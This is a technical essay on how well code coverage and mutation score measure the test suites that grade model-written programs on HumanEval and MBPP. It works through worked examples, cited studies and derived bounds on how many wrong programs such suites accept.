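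Extended suites can also miss errors. Dong had a model look for faults in 150 programs that had passed both the original and the extra tests. The model reported faults in 20 of them. When Dong ran the inputs mentioned in those reports, two programs gave different answers from the reference solution. This does not prove they were wrong, but a count of disagreements between the suites would not have included them.

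### What a false-positive figure should state

Papers that report a false-positive rate should state which model wrote the programs, which version of the extended suite was used, and the time limit. They should also state whether programs had to pass both sets of tests, and whether the rate is a percentage of accepted programs or of wrong ones. They should report the raw number of disagreements between the test suites, how many of these someone confirmed as wrong programs, and the rules used to confirm them. The uncertainty interval should account for programs clustering by task.

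The confirmed share can matter a great deal for strong models. For example, the 71% false-positive rate for Qwen3-Coder-480B on MBPP is based on the assumption that every program that passes only the original tests is wrong. If half of those programs are correct, and the original tests rejected only wrong ones, the rate is 55%, and the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls from 15% to 7%. One half is only an illustration, since Zhang audited models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a much larger model may make different mistakes.

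## What code coverage and mutation score measure

The error rates given so far come from running models' programs on a second, much larger test suite, which most programming tasks do not have. Software engineers have two older ways to judge a test suite that need only the tests and a working program, which for a benchmark task is normally the reference solution. Code coverage is the share of the program that the tests execute. Mutation score is the share of small errors, deliberately added to the program, that the tests detect.

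Take a task in which a function receives an integer x and must return "pass" if x is at least 50 and "fail" otherwise. Any integer is a valid input. The reference solution is:

```python
def grade(x):
    if x >= 50:
        return "pass"
    return "fail"
```

The test suite has two tests: 80 should give "pass", and 20 should give "fail".

### Statements, branches and paths

Statement coverage counts individual instructions:

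statement coverage = statements that at least one test executes / all statements

The body of `grade` has three statements. A test with input 80 executes the `if` line and the first `return`, which gives 67% coverage. A second test with input 20 executes the remaining statement and raises coverage to 100%.

Branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision:

branch coverage = branches that at least one test takes / all branches

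The condition in `grade` can be true or false, so there are two branches, and the two tests cover both.

Branch coverage is stricter than statement coverage. Suppose a function sets its answer to "fail", changes it to "pass" if the input x is at least 50, and then returns it. A single test with the input 80 runs every statement but takes only one of the two branches. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, explains that tests that take every branch also run every statement.

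Path coverage is stricter still. A path is a route through the program from start to finish, and path coverage is the share of possible paths that the tests follow. `grade` has only two paths, but the number grows quickly in longer programs. Ten independent `if` statements in a row have 20 branches and 1,024 paths. A loop that can repeat any number of times has infinitely many paths, so no finite test suite can cover them all.

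Even full path coverage does not make a test suite reliable. The inputs 80 and 20 cover every path in `grade`, yet a program with the pass mark wrongly set to 60 gives the right answer on both. Rapps and Weyuker (1985), in *Selecting Software Test Data Using Data Flow Information*, argued that looking at the order in which code runs is not enough, and proposed also following each value from where the program sets it to where it uses it. The two tests meet that requirement too, because the condition uses x in both tests and is true in one and false in the other.

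Coverage also doesn't measure whether the tests check the program's output. A suite that ran `grade(80)` and `grade(20)` without checking the return values would still have 100% coverage, and it would accept any program that finished without crashing. This matters less for HumanEval and MBPP, whose tests normally compare outputs with expected values. Their main weakness is the choice of inputs.

### Mutants and mutation score

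A mutant is a copy of the reference solution with one small deliberate change. Software usually makes mutants by applying fixed rules, such as replacing one comparison with another or adding one to a number. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's output on the test's input differs from the reference solution's. A mutant survives if no test kills it.

The table gives the outputs of five mutants of `grade`, with wrong answers in bold. The inputs 50 and 49 are not in the original suite.

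| Program | 80 | 20 | 50 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: x at least 50 | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| x greater than 50 | pass | fail | **fail** | fail |
| x at least 51 | pass | fail | **fail** | fail |
| x at least 49 | pass | fail | pass | **pass** |
| x less than 50 | **fail** | **pass** | **fail** | **pass** |
| The two outputs swapped | **fail** | **pass** | **fail** | **pass** |

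The formula for mutation score is:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves the same as the original program. None of these five is equivalent, so the original suite's score is 2/5, or 40%. Adding the input 50 kills two more mutants and raises the score to 80%, and adding 49 raises it to 100%.

The mutation score depends much more on which inputs the suite contains than on how many. The tests 50 and 49 kill all five mutants, while 80 and 20, which also give full branch coverage, kill two. The score also depends on how many mutants behave identically. For integers, "greater than 50" and "at least 51" are the same condition, and the last two mutants also behave identically. Counting each distinct behaviour once would change the scores from 40%, 80% and 100% to 33%, 67% and 100%.

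A suite with a high mutation score can also accept a badly wrong program. Testing only the input 50 kills four of the five mutants, a score of 80%, but a program that returns "pass" for every input would pass that test. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) warns that a partial score is meaningful as an estimate only if the mutants occur in roughly the same proportions as real errors. An 80% score is therefore not evidence that a suite catches 80% of the wrong programs that models write.

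The same boundary errors occur in HumanEval. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.3 wrote tests for a Java version of the date-checking task, whose original Python solution rejected the 31st of every month. One mutant changes `day < 1` to `day <= 1` for months with 30 days, so it rejects April 1, for example. The model tended to test day 0, which both versions reject, or days well inside the month, which both accept, but only a test of the first day of a 30-day month kills the mutant. For another task in the same collection, the model's tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%.

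A test suite's mutation score is usually lower than its coverage because a test covers a line just by running it, but kills a mutant only if it also checks an output that the change alters (OpenDSA's teaching page *Mutation Coverage Advanced Examples*). In *TestGenEval*, Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) asked ten models to write test suites for files from 11 Python projects, and every model's average mutation score was below its average coverage. GPT-4o scored highest on both, with 35.2% coverage and an 18.8% mutation score.

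*Fault-Based Testing* describes two rules for creating mutants that together make a perfect mutation score guarantee full coverage. The first deletes a statement, and a test can kill that mutant only by running the statement in the original program. The second replaces a condition with a fixed "true" or "false", and killing both versions requires a test for each branch. The five mutants of `grade` include neither kind, so the single test 50 could score 80% with half the branches untested.

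### Equivalent mutants

Changing `x >= 50` to `x > 49` does not change the behaviour of `grade`, because no integer lies between 49 and 50. No test can kill this mutant, so it is called equivalent. If a tool counted it as a sixth ordinary mutant, the best possible score would be 5/6, or 83%. Whether a mutant is equivalent can depend on which inputs are valid. If the task allowed decimal numbers, 49.5 would kill this one.

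For most programming languages, no algorithm can decide whether any given mutant is equivalent to the original program. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) argues that, as a result, no automatic method can always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. If such a method existed, anyone could decide whether a mutant was equivalent by running the tests and checking whether its outputs ever differed from the original's.

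Identifying equivalent mutants by hand is slow. Schuler and Zeller (2012) examined a random sample of 140 surviving mutants from seven Java programs and spent about 15 minutes on each, or 35 hours in total. They judged 45% of them to be equivalent. The proportion of survivors that are equivalent rises as a test suite improves. If 10 out of 100 mutants are equivalent, they make up a quarter of the survivors when the tests kill 60 mutants, and two-thirds when the tests kill 85.

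Zhu and colleagues exclude equivalent mutants from the mutation score, while the formula that Wang and colleagues use divides by all mutants. Two papers can therefore report different scores for the same tests, and a score below 100% may not indicate a missing test.

### Errors that the reference solution does not contain

Suppose a model assumes that x is a percentage and writes this:

```python
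def grade(x):
    if x >= 50 and x <= 100:
        return "pass"
    return "fail"
```

This program gives the right answer for 80, 20, 50 and 49, so it earns full reward from a test suite with 100% statement, branch and path coverage and a 100% mutation score. It gives the wrong answer for every integer above 100.

Neither code coverage nor mutation score reflects the gap, because both are computed on the reference solution, which has no condition involving 100. There is no such line for a test to miss and no such number for a mutation tool to change. A test suite can get a perfect score on both and still lack any input that exposes a condition the model added.

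Mutating the model's program instead would expose the problem. Four more mutants could change its second comparison to "less than 100", "at most 99", "at most 101" and "greater than 100". The four tests kill the original five mutants but only the last of these four, so the score is 6/9, or 67%. The three survivors show that the suite lacks tests around 100. But a training run would have to make and run a new set of mutants for every rollout, and someone would still need the correct answers for the new test inputs.

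If the model had put the extra rule in a separate `if x > 100` block, statement coverage of its program would be enough to reveal the gap, since none of the four tests would run the line inside the block. A fault in code that no test runs cannot change any test's result, so the suite cannot detect it.

If no test reaches a branch of the reference solution, any program that is wrong only on the inputs that lead to that branch will pass. With 80 as the only test input, for instance, nothing checks the answers for inputs below 50. Low coverage of the reference solution therefore proves that the suite has a gap, as long as some valid input can reach the untested code, but a suite with full coverage can still have gaps.

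Mutation scores also depend on the reference solution being correct. Suppose a problem requires x to be at least 50, but the reference solution mistakenly requires it to be greater than 50. EvalPlus and similar tools would then record "fail" as the expected answer for 50. The mutant "at least 50" would be the correct program, and a test that killed it would raise the suite's score while denying reward to correct rollouts. *Fault-Based Testing* uses a sample program that converts line endings and had an unnoticed bug. A test with mixed line endings should have killed one of the mutants but did not, because the bug made the original program and the mutant fail in the same way. One of the textbook's writers had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct.

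### The competent programmer hypothesis

A few mechanical changes can represent all the mistakes a programmer might make only if real mistakes resemble those changes, or if tests that catch the changes also catch real mistakes. Both assumptions go back to *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978).

The competent programmer hypothesis is that people write programs that are "close to being correct". Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021) point out in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* that the 1978 paper gave no evidence for it. In 1980, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues stated it formally. If P is a program and Φ is a set of programs close to it, the hypothesis is that either P or some program in Φ is correct.

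If P passes all its tests, and the tests also distinguish P from every program in Φ that behaves differently, then the hypothesis implies that P is correct. If P were wrong, Φ would contain a correct program Q, and some test would give different results for P and Q. Since Q is correct, P would have failed that test, which contradicts the assumption that P passed them all.

In this argument the mutants come from the program under test. A benchmark's mutants come from the reference solution, while the program under test comes from a model, so the hypothesis must be that the model's program is close to the reference solution, not just to some correct program. For example, the reference solution for MBPP's task 267 uses a formula to add up the squares of odd numbers, while many models use a loop. A loop that stops one step too early is very close to a correct loop, but no small edit to the formula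 will produce it. Tests that kill every mutant of the formula may well catch the faulty loop too, but the argument no longer guarantees that they will.

Models' programs vary widely in how close they are to a correct program. ChatGPT's answer to HumanEval's task 58 would have been correct without one unnecessary conversion, while the MBPP program that recognized only the Woodall number 383 was far from correct. Budd and colleagues also assume that the programmer understands the task well, which is a poor assumption when models consistently misread an unclear description. A program based on a misreading may perfectly solve a different task.

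Evidence on whether mutants resemble human programmers' bugs is also mixed. Stein and colleagues summarize two early studies, each of a single project, that classed about 20% and about 85% of bugs as simple. A later study of more than 4,000 open-source projects found that most bug fixes changed too much code to resemble typical mutants. Stein and colleagues tried to recreate 397 bugs from five Java projects by applying chains of mutations to the corrected code. The eleven default rules of Pitest, a widely used mutation tool, exactly recreated the faulty code in 14 of the 471 affected files, and five extra rules raised the number to 27.

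The main obstacle was the kind of change rather than its size, because the rules could not add a new method call or conditional block. The team extrapolated from bugs they had recreated at least in part, and estimated that 40% would need four or fewer mutations and 80% would need 20 or fewer. They took this as support for the hypothesis, but acknowledged that a strict reading, in which one mutation should be enough, would lead to the opposite conclusion.

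Their result is relevant to models because the errors in the task 58 program and the faulty `grade` are both additions, an extra call to `set` in the first and an extra condition in the second. Both mistakes are small enough to fit the competent programmer hypothesis, but standard mutation rules would not produce either.

### The coupling effect

DeMillo and colleagues' other assumption, the coupling effect, is that tests that detect simple errors also detect most complex ones. If it holds, mutants do not have to resemble real mistakes closely.

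The usual justification is that a complex error consists of several simple ones, and a test that exposes one of them will usually expose the combination, unless the errors hide each other. In `grade`, the test 80 kills both the mutant that changes "at least 50" to "at most 50" and the mutant that swaps the outputs. A program with both changes returns "fail" up to 50 and "pass" above it, so it passes the tests 80 and 20 and is wrong only at 50. The larger suite, which kills all five simple mutants, catches this program because it includes the test 50.

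The coupling effect holds exactly for programs as simple as `grade`. If a program compares x once with a fixed number, using `<`, `<=`, `>` or `>=`, and gives one answer on each side, its answer can change only once as x increases. If it returns "fail" for 49 and "pass" for 50, the change must come between them, so the program is correct for every integer.

Budd and colleagues proved a similar result for decision tables, programs that check a fixed list of yes-or-no conditions and then follow the matching rule. Their mutants change a single "don't care" entry to "yes" or "no". If the tests exercise every rule and kill all the non-equivalent mutants, they expose every wrong table with the same conditions and actions. For a table with n conditions and m rules, at most 2nm tests are needed to kill the mutants, compared with 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers. With 20 conditions and 10 rules,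 that is at most 400 tests, compared with about a million combinations. The proof requires each rule to lead to a different set of actions, and the team gives a counterexample for tables that don't meet this requirement.

Both results apply only within a fixed family of programs. The model's version of `grade` makes two comparisons, so the proof that 49 and 50 are enough does not cover it. In a decision table, the limit of 100 would be a new condition, and the theorem does not cover new conditions either.

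Outside such families, the evidence is experimental. According to online notes on the paper, *Hints on Test Data Selection* examined a selection of more than 22,000 mutants with several changes each, and tests designed for simple mutants killed all of them. A. Jefferson Offutt's experiments, published in 1992, also supported the effect. But combinations of mutants may be easier or harder to detect than people's complex mistakes. Yujie, a reader, also raises this question in published notes on Offutt's paper.

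The most direct evidence about models is less favourable. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected faulty programs from five models and concluded that mutants do not couple with models' errors. Test suites chosen for their mutation score detected only 32.2% of the faulty programs. However, the team had deliberately kept the hardest faults, and some programs came from task descriptions that earlier researchers had made unclear on purpose. The suites also had to match only the mutation score of the larger pool the team drew them from, which could be below 100%. The coupling effect concerns tests that detect all the simple errors, so this experiment does not refute it. It does suggest that suites that satisfy the usual measures often miss models' subtler mistakes.

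More varied mutants may help. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) compared mutants with real bugs by checking which tests fail on each. Pitest's mutants had a coupling rate of 23.5%, while the best method that uses a language model to write mutants reached 52.0%. A language model can add an upper limit of 100 to `grade`, which Pitest's default rules cannot do, but the mutant improves the suite only if someone adds a test with an input above 100.

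## Whether coverage and mutation score predict which errors are caught

The extended HumanEval+ suites average 764 tests per task, which makes grading slow. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a much smaller set of tests that would reject nearly the same wrong programs. They tried choosing tests by branch coverage, mutants killed and wrong programs rejected. Their results are the most direct evidence on how well coverage and mutation score identify the tests that HumanEval lacks.

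### Cutting HumanEval+ to a few tests

Each reduced suite contains the task's original tests and as few extended tests as possible. A greedy algorithm picks the extended tests, at each step taking the one that meets the most requirements still unmet. The team ran it with three sets of requirements:

- take every branch of the reference solution that the full suite takes
- kill every mutant of the reference solution that the full suite kills
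- reject every wrong program by other models that the full suite rejects

A suite built to reject GPT-4's wrong programs would do well at rejecting them, so the team left out each model's own programs when building the suite that would grade it (leave-one-out). The suite that graded GPT-4, for example, depended only on other models' errors. This precaution was unnecessary for coverage and mutants because they come from the reference solution.

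The table shows pass@1 for GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The gap is the difference between a model's scores on the original tests and on the full extended suite. The shares are calculated from the published scores.

| Tests used | Tests per task | GPT-4 | Share of gap recovered | ChatGPT | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% | – | 73.2% | – |
| Same branch coverage as the full suite | 11.3 | 86.0% | 20% | 71.3% | 19% |
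| Same mutants killed | 11.4 | 82.9% | 45% | 69.5% | 38% |
| Same wrong programs by other models rejected | about 14 | 78.7% | 80% | 65.2% | 82% |
| All three requirements | about 16 | 78.0% | 85% | 65.2% | 82% |
| Full extended suite | 764.1 | 76.2% | 100% | 63.4% | 100% |

A test suite that matches the full suite's branch coverage catches 4 of the 20 GPT-4 programs that only the extended tests reject. A suite that kills every mutant the full suite kills catches 9 and accepts the other 11.

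The coverage and mutant suites are almost the same size, so the number of tests does not explain why the mutant suite does better. A more likely reason is that killing a mutant restricts the choice of input more than reaching a branch does. Suppose a model's version of `grade` sets the pass mark at 60 instead of 50. The reference solution takes the "pass" branch for the 51 scores from 50 to 100, but only the ten from 50 to 59 expose the error. A random test that covers the branch therefore catches the error about one time in five. Only a score of 50 kills the mutant that sets the pass mark at 51, so any test that kills this mutant also catches the error. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into a method called probabilistic coupling, which estimates how likely a suite is to detect a given fault once it meets a set of testing goals.

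The advantage of mutants disappears for weaker models. The same experiment covered 17 other models, which together wrote 69 programs that only the extended tests reject. Converted into numbers of programs, the published pass@1 scores imply that tests selected by coverage caught 14 of these, tests selected by mutants caught 13, and tests selected by other models' wrong programs caught 66. Perhaps GPT-4 and ChatGPT made more of the small boundary errors that mutants imitate, but the team did not analyze the errors by type.

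Other models' wrong programs work so well because models tend to fail on the same inputs. This method also adds about four tests per task instead of two, which may account for part of its lead. A practical drawback is that it needs a strong suite to identify the wrong programs.

The experiment used one small selection of tests for each requirement. Many other selections would reach the same coverage, and a suite with more tests than the minimum would probably catch more errors. The recovered shares are therefore not general detection rates for suites with full coverage.

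### Published scores for the original suites

HumanEval's reference solutions are so short that almost any reasonable test suite covers most of their code. The solutions average 6.3 statements and 4.4 branches, according to *CodeT* (2022), a paper on using model-written tests to choose among programs. Tests from four of the five models in that paper covered more than 94% of the code on average.

Tufano, Chandel and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Code Coverage without Execution*, split the original HumanEval suites into 1,160 single assertions and measured the coverage of each. They removed the 59% that executed every line of the solution, which left 478. Across all 1,160, assertions missed an average of about 1.5 lines.

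The closest published coverage figures for complete suites come from a Java version of the benchmark. *Using Large Language Models to Generate JUnit Tests* (2023) reports that the hand-written tests cover 88.5% of lines and 93.0% of branches. So suites that accept many wrong programs already had high coverage.

None of these papers reports a mutation score for the original HumanEval suites, or coverage or a mutation score for the original MBPP suites. Hamidi and colleagues cite a 2025 journal article that measured statement coverage, branch coverage and mutation score for two of the four benchmarks they use. They repeat its conclusion that the suites are too weak to expose faulty programs, but not its figures.

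A mutation score for a single HumanEval task would be imprecise. Wang and colleagues generated 1,144 mutants for their Java version, or about 11 per task, so one mutant changes a task's score by around nine percentage points. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) also found that many of these programs produce very few mutants.

Mutation score leaves more room than coverage to show differences between test suites. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), median line coverage was 100% for all 40 combinations of model and prompt, so it could not rank them. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 12 models wrote tests for TestEval, a set of 210 LeetCode programs. The tests averaged 92.2% statement coverage and 82.0% branch coverage, but a mutation score of only 49.7%.

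On the team's own set of 3,909 more complex functions, statement coverage fell to 45.1%, while the mutation score fell only slightly, to 40.2%. Coverage can therefore change a lot while the mutation score changes little.

### Coverage and the number of tests

Larger test suites usually execute more code and catch more errors, so coverage and error detection can rise together even if coverage itself does little to improve detection. Researchers separate the effects of size and coverage by comparing suites with the same number of tests.

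Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether coverage predicts how well a test suite detects errors in five Java systems with up to 724,000 lines of code. They built 31,000 suites by drawing at random from the developers' own tests, with 1,000 suites per system at each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on). They measured each suite's statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, a stricter measure that requires every combination of the conditions in each decision. They measured error detection by counting the mutants each suite killed.

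One study found a moderate to high correlation between coverage and mutants killed without controlling for suite size, but usually a low to moderate correlation among suites of equal size. It classed correlations below 0.4 as low, from 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate, and from 0.7 to 0.9 as high. Stricter kinds of coverage did not predict effectiveness any better. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2021), a summary of the study for programmers, concludes that most of the predictive value comes from the number of tests.

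The study used mutants rather than real bugs, so it shows how well coverage predicts mutation score. It also treated every mutant that the developers' complete suite missed as equivalent. For one system, Apache POI, this excluded 35% of the mutants, some of which a better suite could probably have killed.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014), from the same conference, reported a result more favourable to coverage. It compared suites from many open-source projects instead of many suites for one program. Statement coverage was the best predictor of how many mutants a suite killed. Adding suite size to the statistical model did not improve the predictions, although Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that this is hard to interpret because coverage and size are related.

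Inozemtseva and Holmes asked which of several suites for the same program is better, while Gopinath and colleagues asked how good a project's only suite is. A benchmark is more like the second case, since each task comes with one suite. But open-source projects range from barely to thoroughly tested, while most HumanEval tasks have high coverage, which leaves little variation to base a prediction on.

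### Mutants and real bugs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 bugs that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. They made 480 pairs of test suites in which one suite misses a bug and the other differs only by a new or stronger test that reveals it. If that test also kills mutants that the first suite misses, the bug is coupled to those mutants, and anyone trying to raise the mutation score would have a reason to add such a test.

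The team generated about 230,000 mutants and found that 73% of the bugs were coupled to them. Coupling another 10% would require new or stronger mutation rules, and the remaining 17% had no connection to mutants. In 258 of the 480 pairs, the test that revealed the bug did not increase coverage. Mutation score correlated with real-bug detection more strongly than statement coverage did, across both developers' suites and suites from test-generation tools, and the correlation remained after the team accounted for coverage.

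To examine the effect of suite size, Papadakis and colleagues (2018) drew suites of fixed sizes from pools of developers' tests and automatically generated tests, then compared the suites' mutation scores with the real bugs they caught. Among suites of the same size, most of the correlation between the two disappeared. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) summarize that study and repeat parts of it in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*

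This result is compatible with the 73% coupling rate. Just and colleagues had about 640 mutants for each bug, and only some of them are related to it. If two of the 640 are coupled to the bug, killing both raises the mutation score by 0.3 percentage points. A suite can easily gain more than that by killing mutants in unrelated code. A surviving mutant can therefore reveal a missing test even when the overall score predicts little. In a typical HumanEval task, which has only 11 mutants, killing one relevant mutant raises the score by about 9 percentage points.

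### Test suites that models write

Zhao and colleagues used 318 faulty methods from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with the faulty and corrected version of each program. Eleven language models wrote tests for every method, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 settings. For each method, each setting produced one suite from the corrected code and another from the faulty code, giving 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite caught a bug if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

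The team repeatedly drew 100 methods with their suites and correlated average coverage or mutation score with the share of bugs caught. They did this for all the models together and for each model separately. They also compared the 13 settings using one overall average for each. The table gives the results for tests written from corrected code.

| What the correlation compares | Branch coverage and bugs caught | Mutation score and bugs caught |
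|---|---|---|
| Random draws from all models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Random draws from one model | typically below 0.2 | below 0.4 |
| Averages of the 13 settings | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Averages, 3 tests per suite | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Averages, 5 tests per suite | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Averages, 10 tests per suite | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Models whose tests have higher coverage or mutation scores tend to catch more bugs. But with 13 data points, one or two unusual models could change the result, and a more capable model may simply write tests that do better on every measure. Correlations were lower for the other kinds of coverage, at 0.62 for statement coverage and 0.57 for modified condition coverage.

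The results for a single model are more relevant for judging the suites in a benchmark. They show only a weak relationship between how well a method is covered and whether the tests catch its bugs. Some bugs are much easier to catch than others, so tests can catch an obvious bug in a poorly covered method but miss a subtle one in a fully covered method. Ranking HumanEval tasks by coverage would have the same problem.

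Suite size mattered much less than in the older studies. The correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was only 0.03 across all models. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to models writing more tests for methods that need more, whereas a larger random sample from a whole project's tests covers more code almost automatically. This explanation fits an earlier study that Inozemtseva and Holmes describe, in which suite size alone predicted mutation scores well for four large programs with hand-written tests (correlations of 0.59 to 0.96) but poorly for small programs with automatically generated tests.

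People wrote each HumanEval and MBPP suite for a single function, and in that respect these suites are closer to those in Zhao and colleagues' study. Almost every original MBPP suite has three tests, so size cannot explain much of the difference between MBPP suites.

When the models wrote tests from the faulty code instead, coverage correlated only weakly with bugs caught, even when comparing one model with another. In one example, a Java method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, but the faulty version returns false when they are stored in different types of object. A model wrote a test that expects true when given the correct code, but one that expects false when given the faulty code. The second test runs the faulty line, which increases coverage, but it misses the bug because it expects the wrong result that the faulty code returns.

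Mutation score cannot be used when the starting program has a bug that the tests detect, because the calculation requires every test to pass on that program. Removing the failing tests would remove the ones that found the bug. The same problem arises in benchmarks when the reference solution is wrong.

### Errors in programs that models write

The bugs in Defects4J are human mistakes in large Java projects. Hamidi and colleagues, by contrast, studied errors that five recent models made on four Python benchmarks, including HumanEval and MBPP. The models wrote 233,300 programs, half of them from task descriptions with deliberately added defects. The researchers added tests to the benchmark suites and found 73,785 programs that behaved differently from the reference solution. They discarded programs that failed at least a quarter of the tests, then kept the hardest remaining one to detect for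 each task and model, which left 6,066.

For each faulty program, a model generated a pool of tests. The researchers drew tests from the pool at random and kept only those that raised one chosen measure (statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score), stopping when the selection matched the whole pool on that measure. They repeated this 100 times for every program and measure.

A selection exposes an error if the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs for at least one test input. The next table shows the published exposure rates, averaged over the five models.

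| Benchmark | Statement coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 15% | 18% | 17% |
| MBPP | 34% | 50% | 27% |
| BigCodeBench | 40% | 44% | 47% |
| NaturalCodeBench | 42% | 44% | 39% |
| All four | 33% | 39% | 32% |

Even the tests selected with the best measure exposed fewer than one in five of the HumanEval errors. The paper's abstract describes mutation testing as marginally better than coverage, but in these averages it leads only on BigCodeBench. Branch coverage is well ahead on MBPP, possibly because some short MBPP programs have so few mutants that a handful of tests kills them all and the selection stops early. When the team compared equal numbers of tests, all three measures did little better than random selection.

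The tests' own expected outputs were a much bigger problem. They flagged only 1–2% of the errors on average, because the models had often copied the faulty behaviour into the tests, as in Zhao and colleagues' study. Hamidi and colleagues then hid the code and had a model write new expected outputs from the task description. For tests chosen by mutation score, the detection rate rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. They report no change for tests chosen by coverage, which they attribute to the inputs staying the same. But the inputs also stayed the same for tests chosen by mutation score, so the difference remains unexplained. For a benchmark with correct expected outputs, the exposure rates are the relevant figures.

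Hamidi and colleagues conclude that mutants couple with people's mistakes but not with models'. This conclusion is also difficult to judge because they kept only hard errors, 8% of the faulty programs, while Just and colleagues did not select bugs by difficulty. Most errors were fairly easy to find before the selection. About a third of the tests exposed the median error, so three tests drawn at random would catch it about 71% of the time. A fair comparison would need human and model errors of similar difficulty.

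The choice of errors may also explain part of the disagreement with the HumanEval+ experiment, where tests selected to kill mutants caught about twice as many of GPT-4's errors as tests selected for branch coverage. That experiment included any error the original tests missed, and some of these may have been easy to catch with one well-chosen input.

The two teams also measured coverage and mutants on different programs. Liu and colleagues used the reference solution, while Hamidi and colleagues started from the faulty program. Suppose a reference solution for checking prime numbers has a separate branch for negative numbers, and a model's program lacks that branch. A suite with no negative input leaves the branch in the reference solution uncovered, but it can still reach 100% coverage of the model's program. The reverse is true of the version of `grade` with an unwanted upper limit of 100,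 because only the model's program contains the extra condition.

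## What limits coverage and mutation score can set on reward errors

A test suite's mutation score, even one as high as 95%, does not by itself limit the share of a model's wrong programs that the suite could accept, because the model's errors may be quite different from the mutants. The score does set a limit when combined with a measure of how similar the errors and the mutants are. The steps labelled "derived" below come from the definitions and elementary probability, not from a published result.

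### Two sets of wrong programs

The argument covers one task, one test suite and one fixed policy. It has three premises:

1. The false-positive rate, F, is the chance that the suite accepts a program drawn at random from the policy's wrong programs. This is a published definition, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use in a mathematical analysis of training with imperfect rewards.
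2. If s is the mutation score, then 1 − s is the chance that the suite accepts a mutant drawn at random from the non-equivalent ones. This only rewords the usual definition.
3. Whether a program passes depends only on which inputs it gets wrong, since the suite rejects it if any test uses one of those inputs. Two programs that fail on the same inputs therefore count as having the same error, even if their code looks nothing alike. This step is derived, and it assumes that the expected outputs are right and that programs behave the same way on every run.

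F and 1 − s are thus acceptance rates for two different mixes of errors. Let P(e) be the share of the policy's wrong programs that have error e, and M(e) the share of mutants that have it. The total variation distance between the two mixes is

d = ½ Σ |P(e) − M(e)|

where the sum runs over all errors. The distance is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no error in common. By a standard result, no event can differ in probability by more than d between the two, so (derived)

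(1 − s) − d ≤ F ≤ (1 − s) + d

Ratios give another limit. Suppose that no error is more than C times as common among the policy's wrong programs as among the mutants, so P(e) ≤ C × M(e) for every e. Adding up both sides over the errors that the suite accepts gives (derived)

F ≤ C(1 − s)

C is at least 1 because both sets of shares add up to 100%. The upper limit based on C is more useful for strong suites because it falls to zero as the mutation score approaches 100%, while the limit based on distance never falls below d.

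Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list. The reference solution starts with the first number, goes through the rest and keeps the largest so far. The table gives invented error mixes for the mutants and two policies.

| Error | Mutants | Policy A's wrong programs | Policy B's wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the smallest number | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Skips the second number | 20% | 10% | 10% |
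| Starts from zero, so fails if all numbers are negative | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Ignores minus signs when comparing | 0% | 0% | 10% |

If the tests contain only positive numbers, they can catch the first two errors but not the last two. The mutation score is then 70%. For policy A, C is 2 and d is 30 percentage points, so both upper limits are 60%. The suite does accept 60% of policy A's wrong programs, so neither formula could give a lower limit in every case. Adding the one-item list [−4] catches the programs that start from zero and raises the score to 100%. The ratio limit drops to zero, which is correct, but the distance limit is still 30%.

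### Errors that no mutant contains

Some of policy B's programs ignore minus signs, but none of the mutants do. No finite C covers this error, so the ratio limit does not bound policy B's reward errors. The list [−4] does not expose the error, although [−5, 3] would. A suite with a perfect mutation score can therefore accept 10% of policy B's wrong programs.

A limit is still possible if these errors are counted separately. Let U be the share of the policy's wrong programs whose errors no mutant has, and calculate C from the other errors only. Then (derived)

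F ≤ U + C(1 − s)

With a perfect mutation score, the limit on reward errors is U. But the mutation score can't determine U, because it depends only on the mutants. The unwanted upper limit of 100 in `grade` was an error of this kind.

Published data give a rough idea of how large U can be. One of Liu and colleagues' reduced HumanEval suites killed every mutant that the full extended suite killed. If a program has the same error as a mutant and fails the full suite, it must also fail the reduced one. But 11 of GPT-4's programs failed the full suite and passed the reduced one, so none of them shares an error with any mutant. They make up 28% of GPT-4's 39 wrong programs, and the same calculation for ChatGPT gives 10 of 60, or 17%. U is at least this large for each model, unless faulty tests in the full suite rejected some correct programs.

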